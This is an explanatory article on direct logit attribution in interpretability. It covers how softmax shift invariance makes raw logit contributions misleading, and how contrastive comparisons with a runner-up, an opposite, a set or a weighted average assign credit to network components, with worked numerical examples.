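# Choosing the comparison action when attributing a model's decision to its internal components

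## How a decision is divided among a network's components

Attribution means dividing credit for a neural network's output among the things that produced it. These can be pieces of the input, such as the words of a prompt or the squares of a game board, or parts of the network itself. Work on the network's own parts belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer a trained network into steps a person can follow.

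In *Decision Transformer Interpretability* (2023), Joseph Bloom and Paul Colognese trained a tiny network to steer an agent across a grid to a green goal square while obstacles moved at random. At each step the agent can turn left, turn right or go forward. If it goes forward, researchers can divide the credit for that choice among only a few components: two attention heads, one MLP layer, and the embeddings that turn the agent's view of the grid into numbers. A large language model has thousands of such components and picks from tens of thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words), but researchers divide the credit in the same way.

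### Scores and probabilities

The network finishes each step with one number for every option, called a logit. A higher logit means a more likely choice. To get probabilities, the softmax function raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides by the total:

$$p_a = \frac{e^{z_a}}{\sum_b e^{z_b}}$$

Here $z_a$ is the logit of action $a$, and the sum runs over all the actions. If the logits are 3 for forward, 2 for left and 1 for right, their exponentials are about 20.1, 7.4 and 2.7, so the probabilities are about 67, 24 and 9 percent. The agent takes the most likely action or draws one at random in those proportions. Forward is about 7.4 times as likely as right, which is $e^{3-1}$. That ratio depends only on the gap between the two logits, so adding the same amount to all three would not change the probabilities.

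A language model works the same way with a longer list. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model on which much of this research began, computes a logit for each of the 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary every time it predicts the next token.

### The residual stream and what adds to it

Both GPT-2 and the gridworld agent are transformers, the design behind most current language models. A transformer first turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) called its embedding, which has 1,600 entries in the largest GPT-2. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result to it rather than replacing it. The running total is called the residual stream, and each position in the text has its own.

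*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) builds its account of transformers around this running total, which it describes as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Whatever a layer adds stays in the sum to the end, unless a later layer adds something that cancels it.

Two kinds of layer add vectors to the residual stream. One is the attention layer, which consists of several attention heads, the only parts of a transformer that move information from one position to another. For each position, a head computes a "query" vector and compares it with a "key" vector at that position and every earlier one. A softmax turns the resulting scores into weights that sum to one. The head uses these weights to average a third set of vectors, the "values", and a final matrix turns the average into a vector of the right size to add to the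 residual stream.

Elhage and colleagues point out that an attention layer's output is exactly the sum of what its heads would produce separately. Software usually joins the results of all the heads end to end and multiplies them by one large matrix, but that matrix splits into blocks, one per head, so the output is the same. Credit can be given to a single head only because the heads' contributions add up in this way.

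An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer works on one position at a time. It multiplies the residual stream by a matrix to get a longer vector, typically with four times as many entries, applies a fixed nonlinear function to each entry, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return to the original size. Each entry of the long vector is a neuron. As Nanda explains in *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, every neuron has its own output vector, so the layer's output is also a sum of one term per neuron plus a constant.

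The last matrix, the unembedding, holds one vector for each token or action. An option's logit is the dot product of its vector and the final residual stream, calculated by multiplying their matching entries and adding the results. Most transformers rescale the final residual stream just before this step. Elhage and colleagues leave the rescaling out of their equations, and Bloom and Colognese removed it from their agent.

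### Direct logit attribution

The decomposition now takes two lines of algebra. Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, set it out much like this. The final residual stream is the embedding $x_0$ plus the output $o_c$ of every component $c$:

$$x_{\text{final}} = x_0 + \sum_c o_c$$

The logit of action $a$ is the dot product of this total with the unembedding vector $u_a$, and the dot product of a sum is the sum of the dot products:

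$$z_a = u_a \cdot x_{\text{final}} = u_a \cdot x_0 + \sum_c u_a \cdot o_c$$

Each component contributes one term, and the terms add up to the logit. A component can be a whole layer, an attention head or a neuron, depending on how finely the analyst divides the sum.

As a small example, suppose an agent's residual stream has only two entries, and its unembedding vectors are (1, 1) for forward, (0, 1) for left and (1, 0) for right.

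| Component | Output | Added to forward | Added to left | Added to right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (−1, 1) | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Head 0 | (3, 0) | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Head 1 | (0, 2) | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| MLP layer | (−1, −1) | −2 | −1 | −1 |
| Total | (1, 2) | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The bottom row gives the logits used above, 3, 2 and 1. The components' contributions also add up to the logits in real networks. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026), a study of how language models handle conflicting facts learned in training, applies the decomposition to heads, MLP layers and the embedding, and reports that the sum matches the actual logits to within 0.0001.

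Researchers call this procedure direct logit attribution. It is "direct" because each term counts only what a component adds straight to the logits. *Direct logit attribution* (Wendler, 2024) distinguishes this contribution from the indirect effect, which is how the same output changes the logits through later layers.

The results can be easy to interpret. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) applies the method to a transformer that fills in a grid puzzle, where a digit may not repeat within a column. One head specialised in columns, and its additions to the logits matched this rule. When a digit was already present in a column, the head's output lowered the logit for placing that digit in any cell of the column and slightly raised it in neighbouring columns.

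### Where the method came from

The idea grew out of the logit lens, which nostalgebraist's blog post *interpreting GPT* (2020) introduced. The logit lens applies the unembedding to the residual stream partway through the network, skipping the remaining layers, to see which tokens score highest. In one example, GPT-2 was processing a sentence about GPT-3 and had reached "an aut". An early guess for the rest of the word was "oreceptor", and the correct "oregressive" took over only in later layers. The post warns that the lens shows only part of what happens inside the network.

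The logit lens reads a subtotal of the sum above, covering everything added up to a certain layer. Elhage and colleagues credit the logit lens and then split the subtotal into its parts. They argue that because the residual stream is only a sum of outputs from heads and neurons, it is natural to ask how each of those connects to the logits. They applied this to induction heads, which look for an earlier occurrence of the present token and raise the score of whatever followed it. For passages from the opening of *Harry Potter*, they displayed one such head's "logit effect", the amount it added to the logit of the token that came next. Their models had at most two layers and no MLP layers, an omission they called a major weakness of the work.

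The name settled over the following year or so. *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* (2022) used "logit attribution" on two-layer models to study how training on repeated text damages induction heads. It found the method less helpful for this than looking at the model's error on each token. Nanda's glossary defines the full term as a component's direct contribution to the logit of the true next token. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) describes the method as an extension of the logit lens.

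The logit lens assumes that earlier layers use the same coordinates as the last one, but early layers often don't. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) introduces a "Jacobian lens" that corrects for the change of coordinates and gets readable output from layers where the older lens gives noise. Direct logit attribution doesn't need that correction for its terms to add up correctly, because an early head's output is still one of the terms at the unembedding.

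### Credit to components and credit to inputs

A head's contribution to "forward" describes the network's internal workings, so an analyst can't tell from it which square of the grid mattered. Finding that square requires input attribution, which assigns credit to the words or squares the network received. Getting from components to inputs takes more than a dot product.

Ferrando and colleagues can calculate exactly how much the vector at each position in a layer adds to a logit through attention, but they have to estimate how much of that comes from each input word. After a few layers, attention has mixed information from other words into the vector at each word's position. In their illustration, a model is about to predict "time", and two intermediate vectors add 10 and 4 to its logit. The word "upon" accounts for an estimated half of the first vector and a quarter of the second, so it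 is credited with 5 plus 1, or 6. The method used to estimate these fractions assumes that each layer's vectors are weighted averages of those in the previous layer.

The split by input is also exact in some special cases. Elhage and colleagues note that if a model has only attention layers, and the attention weights from a normal run are recorded and held fixed, the logits become a linear function of the input tokens. MLP layers break this linearity. *DePass* (2025) uses the same procedure to split by component or by input token. It divides the vectors at the start into one piece per component or token, carries each piece through the remaining layers separately, and takes its dot product with the output vector at the end.

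Some methods divide a head's contribution by the position the head drew on. *Summing Up the Facts* does this, and so does *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026), which uses the split to compare how much two sources of text in the same prompt add to the next token's logit. This is more detailed than a total for the head, but it still credits a position in the middle of the network, which already holds information from elsewhere in the text.

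Embeddings can be confusing because they count as components but also look like inputs. Bloom and Colognese list input tokens alongside heads and the MLP layer when they split up a logit. But the embedding's own term covers only its direct path to the output, which skips every layer. In a language model, that path can capture little beyond which token tends to follow the current one, as "Obama" follows "Barack". Anything a word contributes through a head is counted in that head's term.

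The distinction matters for weighing evidence, because much of the experimental work on choosing a comparison deals with inputs. Ferrando and colleagues, for instance, ask which earlier words lead a model to write "has" instead of "have", and check the answer against the rules of grammar. Those rules identify the right word but not the right attention head, so a method's success at finding the word doesn't show that it can find the head.

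### Which number to divide

A component's raw contribution to an action is the amount it adds directly to that action's logit. An analyst can also compare the chosen action with an alternative, called the comparison action or sometimes the foil. The logit difference is the logit of the chosen action minus that of the comparison action, and it equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. A component's contrastive contribution is the amount it adds directly to that difference.

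Which component was most responsible for the invented agent's decision to go forward depends on the comparison. In raw contributions to forward, head 0 leads with 3 and head 1 has 2. When forward is compared with right, head 0 contributes 3 minus 3, or 0, and head 1 leads with 2. When forward is compared with left, head 0 leads with 3 and head 1 contributes 0. None of these answers contains an error, because each column of contributions adds up exactly to the number it divides, whether that is 3, 2 or 1. The analyst has to choose which number to divide, because the decomposition doesn't determine it.

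## Why a raw contribution does not explain a choice

As mentioned earlier, adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. To prove it, call the amount $t$. Every exponential gains a factor of $e^t$, and the factor cancels:

$$\frac{e^{z_a+t}}{\sum_b e^{z_b+t}} = \frac{e^t\, e^{z_a}}{e^t \sum_b e^{z_b}} = \frac{e^{z_a}}{\sum_b e^{z_b}} = p_a$$

The number $t$ can vary between inputs or depend on anything inside the network, and the probabilities stay the same as long as every action's logit gets the same $t$. Conversely, two sets of logits that give the same probabilities can differ only by a shared number, because $z_a - z_b = \log(p_a/p_b)$. The probabilities therefore determine the differences between logits but not their overall level.

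Suppose one component adds 4 to every logit. Its raw contribution to the chosen action is 4, which may well be the largest in the network. But this 4 is a uniform shift, like $t$, so it has no direct effect on the choice. The component could still affect the choice indirectly if later components use its output.

### A worked example

Three components, A, B and C, add these amounts to an agent's logits:

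| Component | Forward | Left | Right | Forward minus left | Forward minus right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 2 |
| C | 0.5 | −1.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 6 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 |

Forward has a probability of 0.787. A contributes 4 of forward's 6 points, so an analyst who looked only at raw contributions would give A two thirds of the credit for the decision. But as the last two columns show, A contributes nothing to forward's advantage over left or right. C supplies all of the advantage over left, and B supplies all of the advantage over right.

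Deleting each component's row in turn, and leaving the other two as they are, shows which account fits the agent's behaviour:

| Deleted | Logits (forward, left, right) | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6, 4, 4 | 0.787, 0.107, 0.107 |
| A | 2, 0, 0 | 0.787, 0.107, 0.107 |
| B | 4.5, 2.5, 4.5 | 0.468, 0.063, 0.468 |
| C | 5.5, 5.5, 3.5 | 0.468, 0.468, 0.063 |

Without A, the agent behaves exactly as before. Without B, forward ties with right, and without C it ties with left.

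The raw ranking also overstates B's importance relative to C's. B's raw contribution is three times C's, yet deleting either one lowers the probability of forward by the same amount. B's row is C's row with left and right swapped and 1 added to every action, and that shared 1 accounts for the entire difference in their raw contributions.

### Same predictions, different contributions

Real networks rarely have a component as tidy as A. Shared amounts are mixed into every component's contribution, and the mixture depends on an arbitrary feature of the unembedding. Suppose an engineer adds the same vector $v$ to the unembedding vector of every action. A component with output $o_c$ then contributes

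$$(u_a + v)\cdot o_c = u_a \cdot o_c + v \cdot o_c$$

The extra term is the same for every action, so no probability changes on any input. The raw contributions do change.

In the small agent of the previous section, head 0 had the output (3, 0) and made the largest raw contribution to forward, 3. If the engineer adds (−1, 0) to all three unembedding vectors, the one for forward becomes (0, 1), so head 0 contributes 0 to forward and head 1 now makes the largest contribution, 2. All three logits fall by 1, from 3, 2 and 1 to 2, 1 and 0, so the agent moves as it did before. Head 0 contributes 3 to the gap between the forward and left logits in both versions.

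In *Softmax Reparameterization for Output-Head Quantization*, Kadav, Flores and colleagues (2026) used this freedom to store language models' unembeddings at lower numerical precision. They searched for shifted versions that give the same predictions but are less affected by rounding. For models with an ordinary softmax output, the KL divergence (a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are) between the original and shifted versions was about $10^{-9}$ or less before rounding. For Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, the best shift was to subtract four times the vocabulary's average vector from every vector. Raw contributions computed on the two versions of Phi would divide up the credit differently, even though the predictions are identical. Kadav and colleagues call the part shared by all the vectors "unidentifiable from prediction probabilities".

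Gemma 4, Google's model and one of the seven tested, needed a correction because it applies soft-capping, which replaces each logit $z$ with $c \tanh(z/c)$ before the softmax and so compresses large values. Adding the same amount to every logit before the cap therefore narrows the gaps between them. With a cap of $c = 30$, the probability of forward in the three-component example would be 0.78 when A adds 4 to every action, but only 0.44 if A added 40. A could thus lower the top action's probability, though it still couldn't change which action ranks first. The rescaling that most transformers apply before the unembedding causes a similar complication, because deleting A's output changes the factor that multiplies every other component's output.

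### Heatmaps that move while the classifier stays the same

Researchers on image classifiers ran into this problem before it received much attention in work on components. A common way to explain such a classifier is to take the gradient of one class's logit, which measures how quickly the logit would change if each pixel changed slightly, and to display it as a heatmap. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, take any function $g$ of the image $x$ and add it to the logit $f_i$ of every class $i$:

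$$\tilde f_i(x) = f_i(x) + g(x), \qquad \nabla \tilde f_i(x) = \nabla f_i(x) + \nabla g(x)$$

The new classifier gives every image the same probabilities as the old one and has the same training loss. But $g$ can be anything, so the heatmap can be almost anything. Srinivas and Fleuret conclude that individual logits and their gradients are "meaningless on their own".

They add that gradients of the loss can also be unreliable, because adding a tiny, rapidly oscillating wave to the loss barely changes its value but can change its gradient enormously. Direct logit attribution avoids this problem, which affects gradients in general, by adding up the components' actual contributions to the logit.

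In *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, Lerma and Lucas (2023) built a classifier of this kind by adding one connection to VGG19, a network trained to label photographs. The connection sums the activity in the top left corner of the last pooling layer, multiplies it by 10 and adds the result to the logit of every class. They then applied Grad-CAM, a popular method that uses logit gradients to weight a network's feature maps, which are grids showing where in the image each learned feature appears.

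In Lerma and Lucas's original network, the heatmap for "soccer ball" fell on the ball. In their altered network, it fell on the upper left corner, as did the heatmaps for a maze and a dog. The two networks gave identical outputs, and heatmaps computed from the probabilities did not move. Lerma and Lucas show only a few images, but their algebra applies to any image.

Further training would not repair the altered network. The loss depends on the probabilities, which don't depend on the added amount, so no error signal reaches the extra connection. If both networks started training from the same weights, they would end with the same weights.

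Lerma and Lucas contrast this with a classifier that recognises horses by a watermark that happens to appear on horse photographs. A heatmap that highlights the watermark correctly exposes a fault in that classifier. In the altered VGG19, the heatmap highlights the corner because of a connection that does not affect the answer.

An obvious response is to explain the probability instead of the logit. In a companion paper, *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023), Lerma and Lucas work out how the probability of class $c$ responds to an activation $x$. Their result can be arranged as

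$$\frac{\partial p_c}{\partial x} = p_c\left(\frac{\partial z_c}{\partial x} - \sum_i p_i \frac{\partial z_i}{\partial x}\right)$$

The bracket is the change in the class's own logit minus the probability-weighted average change over all the classes. If an activation raises every logit at the same rate, the two terms cancel, however high that rate is. One of two such activations could therefore have a much larger logit gradient than the other, and which one does could differ between training runs, even though neither affects the choice in any run.

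The probability also has a drawback, because its gradient shrinks towards zero for every activation when the network is nearly certain of class $c$. The weighted average is then almost equal to the change in $z_c$. Lerma and Lucas therefore still see a case for logits in methods affected by vanishing gradients, such as Grad-CAM, but prefer probabilities for other methods.

### Shifted sizes and reversed signs

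A class activation map is a weighted sum of feature maps, with one weight for each feature-class pair, so it is closer to a division among components than a pixel gradient is. *Beyond Softmax* (Oh and Noh, 2025) derives two distortions of these maps from the shift proof.

In what is called additive logit shift, adding the same number to a single feature's weights for all the classes leaves every probability unchanged but brightens the heatmap wherever that feature appears. In sign collapse, a large number is subtracted from every weight. Features that counted in favour of a class then seem to count against it, and regions that the heatmap used to highlight go dark. The same can happen to component B. Subtracting 2 from each of its entries gives (−0.5, −0.5, −2.5), so B appears to oppose going forward, although it still provides the whole advantage of forward over right.

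Oh and Noh's remedy is to train a second output layer that makes a separate yes-or-no judgement about each class. Adding the same amount to every class's score would change those judgements, so training fixes the level of the scores. The results were mixed. In one test they kept only the highlighted parts of car photographs and measured how far the classifier's confidence fell. With a VGG-16 network, the second layer cut the average drop from 56 to 10 percent for Grad-CAM but raised it from 31 to 44 percent for plain class activation maps. Another problem is that the new heatmaps describe the second output layer, while the original softmax layer still picks the class.

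Setpal and Liu (2026), in *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy*, keep the softmax layer and change the question. They work with heatmaps whose values add up exactly to the logit, as the terms of direct logit attribution do. They prove that adding any grid of numbers to the heatmaps of all the classes leaves the prediction unchanged. Subtracting one class's heatmap from another's removes this freedom, and the differences are enough to recover the probability:

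$$p_a = \frac{1}{\sum_b e^{-(z_a - z_b)}}$$

For the three-component agent, the gaps between forward and the three actions (itself included) are 0, 2 and 2, which gives $1/(1 + 2e^{-2})$, or 0.787 again. Setpal and Liu also show that an image patch has no influence on the prediction if its difference is zero against every rival class. Component A meets the corresponding condition, but B and C don't, because each has a zero difference against only one rival.

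### Whether ordinary training avoids the problem

Nobody adds hidden connections to the networks that researchers normally study, so the shared part might be small in practice, and there is good evidence that it often is for image classifiers. *DiffGradCAM* (Piland, Sweet and Czajka, 2025) compared ordinary Grad-CAM heatmaps with heatmaps for the same logit minus the average of the other logits. The mean squared difference between heatmaps scaled from 0 to 1 was below 0.001 across 5,000 photographs and four standard networks.

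When Piland and colleagues subtracted the largest rival logit instead of the average in the same experiment, the difference rose to between 0.03 and 0.09. So even where the shared part is negligible, a raw heatmap can differ noticeably from one that explains why the network preferred a class to its closest competitor.

They also briefly retrained the networks to push their heatmaps toward the edges of the picture. This changed the Grad-CAM heatmaps by 0.10 to 0.25. The heatmaps with the average subtracted changed by only 0.04 to 0.06 in three of the networks, but slightly more than Grad-CAM's in the fourth. Subtracting the average removes a shared shift exactly, but retraining can also change other things.

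We have less reason to be confident about language models. *Neural Mechanics* (2020) shows that, because of the softmax, the loss gradients for the final layer's weights always sum to zero across the outputs. Plain gradient descent would therefore leave the average unembedding vector at its initial value. But language models are usually trained with Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the step size for each weight separately, so the steps no longer cancel.

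*Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg, 2026) cites earlier work that attributes a drift of all the output vectors in a common direction to the Adam optimizer. The average logit is the dot product of the average output vector and the final residual stream, so this drift can shift all the logits together. In the paper's own experiments on small models, of 16 to 221 million parameters, the average logit diverged at high learning rates. Two standard remedies, soft-capping and a penalty called z-loss, kept it bounded but negative. The sum of the raw contributions therefore depends partly on training settings, even without an adversary.

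### Why logit gradients look structured

If logit gradients could look like anything, it is puzzling that in ordinary classifiers they tend to pick out recognisable objects. Srinivas and Fleuret propose that a classifier contains an implicit density model, meaning a model of how common different inputs are. The logits can be read as describing the joint probability of an image $x$ and a class $i$:

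$$p(x, i) = \frac{e^{f_i(x)}}{Z}$$

$Z$ is a constant that makes the total probability equal one. Applying Bayes' rule to this formula recovers the softmax. If the classes are equally common, a high logit for "dog" means that the image is a typical picture of a dog, and the gradient points towards more typical ones. Adding $g(x)$ to every logit changes how common the image is under the implicit model but does not change the odds between classes. Training a classifier constrains only these odds, but Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that it also happens to bring the implicit model close to the real distribution of images, and that this gives the gradients their structure.

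They tested the idea by training an 18-layer network in four ways on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. They used score matching, which pulls the implicit model towards the real distribution of images, and also ran it in reverse to push the model away. To check the effect, they adjusted random images to raise the logit of a class and had a separately trained classifier try to identify the results.

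| Training | Accuracy on real photographs | Generated images identified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 78.0% | 59.5% |
| With score matching | 72.2% | 72.8% |
| With reversed score matching | 74.9% | 16.4% |
| With a penalty on large gradients | 76.6% | 80.1% |

They then tested the gradients by deleting the pixels that each network's gradients marked as least relevant and measuring how well the network kept its accuracy. Accuracy held up best with score matching and the gradient penalty, and worst with reversed score matching. Because the better networks might have just been more robust to missing pixels, Srinivas and Fleuret repeated the test on the standard network alone, using each of the four sets of gradients to choose which pixels to delete. Gradients from the score-matched and penalised networks identified its unimportant pixels better than its own gradients did.

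This is good evidence that a better implicit model produces better gradients. It also suggests that attractive gradients are weak evidence of how well a network tells classes apart, since reversed score matching gave higher accuracy than score matching but much worse gradients. It is less clear whether the explanation holds for ordinary training, because the standard network was a poor model of photographs and assigned higher density to noisy images than to real ones. Srinivas and Fleuret leave open why ordinary training would align the implicit model with the data, and why a simple gradient penalty produced the most recognisable images.

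Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) later revised the account in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* They studied networks trained to withstand small changes to the image, whose gradients look much more like the objects in the picture than a standard network's do. They attribute this resemblance to modelling the parts of an image that distinguish the classes, such as the bird but not the branch behind it. They prove that the gradients of the best possible classifier stay within those parts. The proof concerns a classifier's probabilities, which don't change when the same amount is added to every logit, so it doesn't justify using a raw logit to explain a choice.

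### What a raw logit can still tell

A raw logit may still carry information that the probabilities omit. If the density account is roughly right, the logit reflects how well an input fits a class, whereas the probability reflects only how much better the input fits that class than the alternatives.

*Estimating LLM Uncertainty with Evidence* (2025) applies a similar idea to language models. When a model has to name a president, many names are suitable, so each gets a low probability even though all of them are well supported. When the question is about the future of the universe, the model may have only one hypothesis, which gets a high probability because it has no competitors. The size of the logits can help distinguish the two cases. *Do LLMs Know a Good Hypothesis When They See One?* (2026) uses raw logits alongside ordinary likelihoods to rank scientific hypotheses, and finds that logit-based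 scoring beats asking a model to judge them.

Such uses compare inputs within a single trained model, and they work only to the extent that training happened to make the overall level informative. The shifted version of Phi would make the same predictions but give different readings. If Component A added 4 to every action in familiar positions and 1 in unfamiliar ones, a researcher could use it to detect unfamiliar positions, but it would still not favor going forward over going left.

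The distinction also affects how researchers test an explanation. Srinivas and Fleuret point out that deleting pixels and recording the change in a logit measures the implicit density model, not the classifier's decision. They recommend recording changes in probability or accuracy. The same applies to deleting components. Removing A lowers the logit of forward from 6 to 2, a much bigger fall than removing B or C causes, but the agent still chooses exactly as it did before.

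## Choosing the alternative to compare with

In the three-action example, B explains why the agent went forward rather than right, and C explains why it went forward rather than left. Both explanations are correct because they answer different questions. An analyst therefore has to decide what they want to know about the decision before choosing a comparison action.

Philosophers of science had already made this point about explanation in general. In *The Scientific Image*, van Fraassen (1980) notes that someone who asks why Adam ate the apple may want to know why he ate it and not some other fruit, or why he ate it instead of handing it back to Eve. "Because he was hungry" is a good answer only if the alternative was handing it back. Van Fraassen calls the set of alternatives the contrast class. He argues that it depends on the context in which someone asks the question, so neither the event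 nor accepted scientific theories determine it.

Lipton's *Making a Difference* gives the example of a famine in India. A drought may explain why the famine came this year and not in other years, while the government's failure to store food may explain why it struck India and not other countries. Changing the alternative can also spoil an explanation. If Johnson runs well at altitude and Christie doesn't, a high-altitude race may explain why Johnson beat Christie, but not why Johnson beat Williams, who also runs well at altitude. Lipton therefore rejects the idea that we can explain an event by itself and then add that it ruled out the alternative, because such an explanation would hold whatever the alternative was. Raw contributions have the same defect, since they give a component the same credit for "forward" whichever action the agent passed over.

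Lipton himself proposes that an explanation must cite a cause of the actual event that has no counterpart in the alternative. For example, the philosopher David Lewis went to Monash University rather than Oxford in 1979 because Monash had invited him, provided that Oxford had not. His wish to be near good friends also drew him to Monash, but it doesn't explain why he chose Monash over Oxford, because he had good friends in Oxford too. Subtracting a component's contribution to one logit from its contribution to another applies the same test.

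Lipton does not say what to do when there are several differences and some work against others. For direct contributions to a logit difference, we can resolve this by adding the contributions, because each has a size and a sign and they sum to the logit difference.

Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, applied Lipton's idea to language models. They gave GPT-2 the prompt "Can you stop the dog from", which it continued with "barking". Methods that explain "barking" alone usually give most credit to the word just before it, which explains little beyond why a verb ending in "-ing" should follow. When Yin and Neubig asked why the model predicted "barking" instead of "crying", the word "dog" stood out. When the alternative was "walking", "stop" stood out. They credited input words rather than components, but the choice of alternative raises the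 same issue for both.

### The runner-up and the opposite

The runner-up, the action with the second-highest logit, came closest to being chosen, so comparing the chosen action with it is the most informative about why the model made that choice. If a component contributes more to the gap between the two logits than the gap itself, then, ignoring indirect effects, the runner-up would have had the higher logit without that contribution.

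One drawback is that the runner-up changes from one input to the next, so averaging a head's contributions over a thousand decisions would mix comparisons with many different alternatives. The result can also be unstable when two alternatives are nearly tied. Left and right tie exactly in the three-action example, so a rounding error could decide whether B or C gets all the credit. In a language model, the runner-up may also be a trivial variant of the chosen token, such as the same word with a capital letter, in which case the comparison explains only the capitalisation.

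Comparing an action with its opposite avoids some of these problems. Researchers can compare "has" with "have", or turning left with turning right, on every input in a dataset and average the results. Swapping the two options only reverses the sign of each contribution, so a head that contributes +2 to "has" over "have" contributes -2 to "have" over "has".

But many actions have no single opposite. Going forward is no more the opposite of turning left than of turning right. In one of Lipton's examples, a rise in temperature explains why the mercury in a thermometer rose rather than fell, but not why it rose rather than breaking the glass. An opposite may also have had almost no chance of being chosen. The contributions would still add up correctly, but they would explain why the network didn't choose an action that was already very unlikely.

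### Comparing with several alternatives at once

An analyst may want to know why the agent went forward instead of turning, in either direction. The comparison is then with a named set of actions, $S$, which works like van Fraassen's contrast class. In a language model, the set might contain all the plural verbs that could come next. The natural quantity to explain is the logarithm of the chosen action's probability divided by the total probability of the set:

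$$\log\frac{p_a}{\sum_{j\in S}p_j} = z_a - \log\sum_{j\in S}e^{z_j}$$

This quantity doesn't split exactly into one term per component, because the last part is not a sum of logits. Its gradient is simpler. Differentiating gives

$$\nabla z_a - \sum_{j\in S} w_j \nabla z_j = \sum_{j\in S} w_j \nabla (z_a - z_j), \qquad w_j = \frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_{k\in S}e^{z_k}}$$

Each weight $w_j$ is an action's share of the set's total probability, so the weights add up to one, which makes the two sides equal. For small changes, comparing with a set is therefore the same as taking a weighted average of comparisons with its members.

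If $S$ contains every action, including the chosen one, the total probability is 1 and each weight is simply the action's probability:

$$\nabla \log p_a = \sum_j p_j \nabla (z_a - z_j)$$

The gradient of the log-probability is thus an average of pairwise comparisons, weighted by the network's own probabilities. An analyst who explains a log-probability without naming an alternative is still comparing the action with all of them. Lerma and Lucas derived the same expression, multiplied by $p_a$, for the gradient of a probability.

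To assign credit to a component, the analyst averages its contrastive contributions using the same weights. In the three-action example, left and right each have a probability of about 0.107. B contributes nothing to the lead over left and 2 to the lead over right, so it gets 0.213. C also gets 0.213. A simple average would give each of the three actions, including forward itself, a weight of one third, so B and C would each get 2/3, or about 0.667.

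| Forward compared with | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Right | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| The average of all three actions | 0 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 1.333 |
| All three, weighted by probability | 0 | 0.213 | 0.213 | 0.426 |
| Left and right only, weighted by probability | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

A gets no credit in any row, because all of these comparisons cancel a shared shift.

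When no single action or token represents the kind of action in question, the analyst can use a named set as the alternative. Someone has to choose the set's members, and that choice affects the answer. For example, if a set of plural verbs leaves out a likely one, the comparison won't show what kept the model from choosing that verb.

### The average over all actions

Comparing with the average is especially easy to compute. An engineer subtracts the average unembedding vector $\bar u$ from the vector of every action, which is called centring the unembedding. A component with output $o_c$ then contributes

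$$(u_a - \bar u)\cdot o_c = u_a\cdot o_c - \frac{1}{n}\sum_j u_j\cdot o_c$$

where $n$ is the number of actions. Centring removes any vector that someone might have added to all the unembedding vectors. It also leaves every pairwise comparison available, because $\bar u$ cancels when one centred contribution is subtracted from another. As a way of fixing the arbitrary level of the logits, it has little against it.

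The unweighted average works less well for explaining a decision, because an action with almost no chance of being chosen counts as much as the closest rival. Suppose the three-action agent can also sound a horn, and A adds 4 to that action's logit, B adds 1.5 and C adds −15.5. The horn's logit is −10 and its probability is below one in ten million, so the agent behaves just as before. But compared with the new average, B's credit falls from 0.667 to 0.5, while C's rises to 4.5. C now seems nine times as important as B because of an action the agent almost never takes. If the average is weighted by probability, B and C both still get 0.213.

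At most points in a text, nearly all the tokens in a language model's vocabulary would make no sense as the next token. Comparing "barking" with the average therefore mostly shows why the model ranked it above a random token. That can help explain why the model predicted a verb, but it is less useful for explaining why it predicted "barking" rather than another verb.

An older proposal in philosophy, which van Fraassen attributes to Bengt Hansson, also used an average. It counts an answer as good if it makes the event more probable than the average member of the contrast class. Van Fraassen objects that people who take vitamin C for a cold almost always recover, so vitamin C would count as a good explanation of recovery even if it had no effect. Centred contributions avoid this particular problem because they measure what a component adds, not how probable the action is when the component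 is present.

### Weighting by probability

Weighting alternatives by their probability reduces the influence of very unlikely ones and doesn't require a list of specific alternatives to compare with. It also matches the usual training objective of language models, which is to raise the log-probability of the correct next token.

The weighting can change the credit considerably. In the small agent with logits of 3, 2 and 1, head 0 contributed 3 to the lead over left only, and head 1 contributed 2 to the lead over right only. Comparing with the unweighted average gives head 0 a credit of 1 and head 1 a credit of 0.667. Weighting by probability gives them 0.734 and 0.180, so head 0 has about four times as much credit as head 1. The gap widens because left was the more probable alternative, and head 0 contributed to the lead over it.

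Like the gradient of a probability, these credits shrink when the network is confident, because the other actions then have very little weight. Leaving forward out of the set, as in the last row of the table, prevents this because the other actions' weights then add up to one. The credits then explain the log-odds of going forward, $\log(p_a/(1-p_a))$.

Weighted credits also describe small changes better than large ones. B's weighted credit is 0.213, but deleting B lowers the log-probability of forward by about 0.52. As B's contribution shrinks, right becomes more likely, but the credit still weights it by its original probability. For the same reason, the credits add up to 0.426 rather than to the log-probability, which is −0.240. The difference is the entropy, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are.

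Any average over alternatives can also hide opposite effects. Suppose a component raises forward's lead over left by 2 and lowers forward's lead over right by 2. If left and right are equally likely, the component's average credit is zero, and an analyst who looked only at the average would overlook it even though it strongly affects both comparisons.

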